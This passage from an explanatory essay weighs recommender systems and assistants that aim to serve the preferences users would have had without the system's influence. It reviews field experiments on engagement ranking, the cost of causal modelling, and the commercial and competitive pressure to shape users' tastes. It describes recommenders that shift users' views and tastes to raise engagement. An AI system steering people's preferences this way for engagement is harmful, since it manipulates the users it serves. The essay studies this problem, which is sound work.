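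A general assistant may do all of these jobs for one person in an afternoon. Its developer could treat different things as delicate in different tasks, but that requires a way to tell which task the assistant is doing. The task can also change partway through a conversation, for example from booking a holiday to discussing whether to leave a marriage.

### What happened when platforms changed their rankings

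Several field experiments have replaced or adjusted engagement ranking, which orders content by how likely users are to click, watch or reply. None ranked content by what users would have wanted without the platform's influence, so they provide only indirect evidence about the design.

*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) reports the experiment closest to the random baseline, run on an Indian video platform similar to TikTok. The platform showed random posts to 2 million users for a month and kept its usual personalised feed for 6 million others. Users shown random posts spent 35% less time on the platform and viewed 14% fewer posts. They also saw 27% fewer "toxic" posts, which a Google classifier had rated as likely to drive people out of a discussion. But they were 18% more likely to share the toxic posts they did see.

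The users in the experiment got random content, so the 35% doesn't measure how much usefulness is lost by serving the uninfluenced person. A path-specific recommender uses random content only to work out what somebody's tastes would have been, and then tries to satisfy those tastes. Someone who would have loved cricket videos under the baseline would get cricket videos from it, while a random recommender could show them almost anything.

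We can learn more from the experiment about how far tastes move. In a follow-up survey of over 8,000 users, Kalra found no difference in political attitudes between the two groups, and could rule out differences as small as 5 percentage points. If a month without personalisation changes people so little, a baseline restarted every month would describe someone much like the actual user. Serving that person would then reduce usefulness only slightly, but it would also do little to protect users.

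However, the users had been on the platform before the experiment began, and removing an influence may not undo it. In 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users of X to its algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks (*The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, 2026). Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one raised users' engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and made their views on policy and current events more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations. Switching the other way had no comparable effect on users' views, and their engagement fell by only 0.06 standard deviations, which could be chance. Neither switch significantly affected well-being.

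Part of the explanation seems to be that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was gone. This is the difference between a stepwise and a run-on baseline in a real population. But the two groups in this study had already chosen different feeds, so they may have differed in other ways too.

Other experiments kept personalisation but changed which posts it promoted. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to give 9,386 people either their normal feeds or one of five alternatives on Facebook, Reddit and X. The alternatives promoted constructive posts, posts likely to appeal to both parties, or reliable news, and ran for up to six months around the 2024 US election. Average daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. Stray and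 colleagues conclude that platforms may not all have found the best available trade-off between their own interests and society's.

Users reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.038 standard deviations, mostly because of two alternative rankings, one that added news and one that showed posts challenging political stereotypes. So a ranking can barely reduce use of a platform and still please people a little less. The extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media on their phones, so changing the rankings on phones too might have larger effects. The rankings were also designed to make people less hostile to the other party, a kind of influence that a path-specific agent would have no reason to attempt.

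In a smaller experiment, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) moved hostile political posts down X users' feeds for a week (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*). Those users reported less anger and sadness while scrolling than a control group, and the time they spent on X did not change significantly. That part of the study had 727 people, so a small drop in use could have gone undetected.

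The best commercial results come from asking users what they think. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a model that now helps rank videos, trained on viewers' survey answers about how well a video matches their interests. In a test with over 10 million users, high ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%. *Retentive Relevance* reports that another survey-based signal improved engagement, retention and content quality in a 14-day test.

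These results show that engagement ranking can miss what people want. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) surveyed 806 Twitter users about individual tweets and found that they did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm had picked for them. But people answer surveys with the preferences they actually have, including any the platform has changed. The surveys are therefore evidence for measuring actual preferences better, not evidence of how much usefulness would be lost by serving the preferences people would have had without the platform's influence.

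### The cost of the model

Farquhar and colleagues' method added little to training time, but they already knew the rules of their simulation. Outside a simulation, most of the work is finding those rules. A developer has to draw a causal diagram of how the system affects its users, which is difficult when it is unclear how to divide a person's life into separate variables. The developer also has to at least partly measure states such as beliefs and decide which of them are delicate.

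The 2022 recommender paper simplified the problem heavily to make it manageable. The circle of possible tastes had only 36 segments, and the recommenders could choose from only six kinds of selection. Training took less than half an hour on a laptop. The baseline was also random, and because random selections don't depend on what a user has clicked, the model could predict natural preferences directly. A baseline that responds to the user, such as a human tutor, would require the developer to simulate an alternative history for each person, choice by choice.

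Collecting the data would also reduce usefulness. Half of the 10,000 histories came from a system that showed random selections 80% of the time, and a company that wanted similar data would have to give real users a lot of random content. Kalra's figures suggest that if 1% of users receive random posts and spend 35% less time on the platform, total time falls by about 0.35%. A platform with 200 million users could accept that loss. A small company would need to include a much larger share of its users to learn as much, and a therapy service could hardly give random advice to any of its patients.

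Even a large random group shows only what people become on average, so the developer still needs a model to work out what one user would have been like. Small changes to a feed can have surprisingly large effects. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a campaign of reminder videos that altered at most one in 400 of the recommendations a typical user received. Total use rose by about 2% that week and night-time use by nearly 15%, and the rise in engagement lasted several weeks. Removing a recommender is a far bigger change, and its effects on one person over several years would presumably be much harder to predict.

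### Commercial pressure

A company would have to pay for all this to sell a product that may please its users less. Cunningham writes in *Ranking by Engagement* that users with engagement-ranked feeds consistently stay with a platform longer, and spend more time on it, than users with chronological feeds. Cunningham also writes that individual teams often have targets for short-run engagement. A team with such a target would choose the recommender that scored 7.49 over the one that scored 5.28.

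Competition makes this worse. In Kalra's experiment, the users who had previously seen the most toxic content cut their viewing the most and reported spending more time on other apps. Suppose one music service serves the listener you would have been, and its rival is free to change your tastes. If you try the rival for a month and it changes them, its songs will suit you better than the first service's, and you will have good reason to stay. The first service can't win you back by adapting to your new tastes unless it resets its baseline to them.

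The results from Meta and X show that companies can change their rankings somewhat without losing users. But Meta reports that every use of its survey model has improved user retention, and companies will probably adopt changes like that without being asked. The difficult case is a change that makes users better off by some standard but makes them use the product less.

Customers could in principle demand such a product, as Alice might when she first asks for help with her diet. Parents choosing an app for a child, or a firm buying a coding assistant, might also pay for one that gains nothing by influencing its users. But the benefit is hard to see, because a listener who notices every song she dislikes still can't notice the tastes that a more manipulative service would have given her.

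Kalra concludes that regulation would have to cover all platforms, because users can move from one to another. A rule requiring companies to serve the uninfluenced user would also have to specify who chooses the baseline. A company that chose its own baseline could pick one under which people would have come to want whatever it already shows them.
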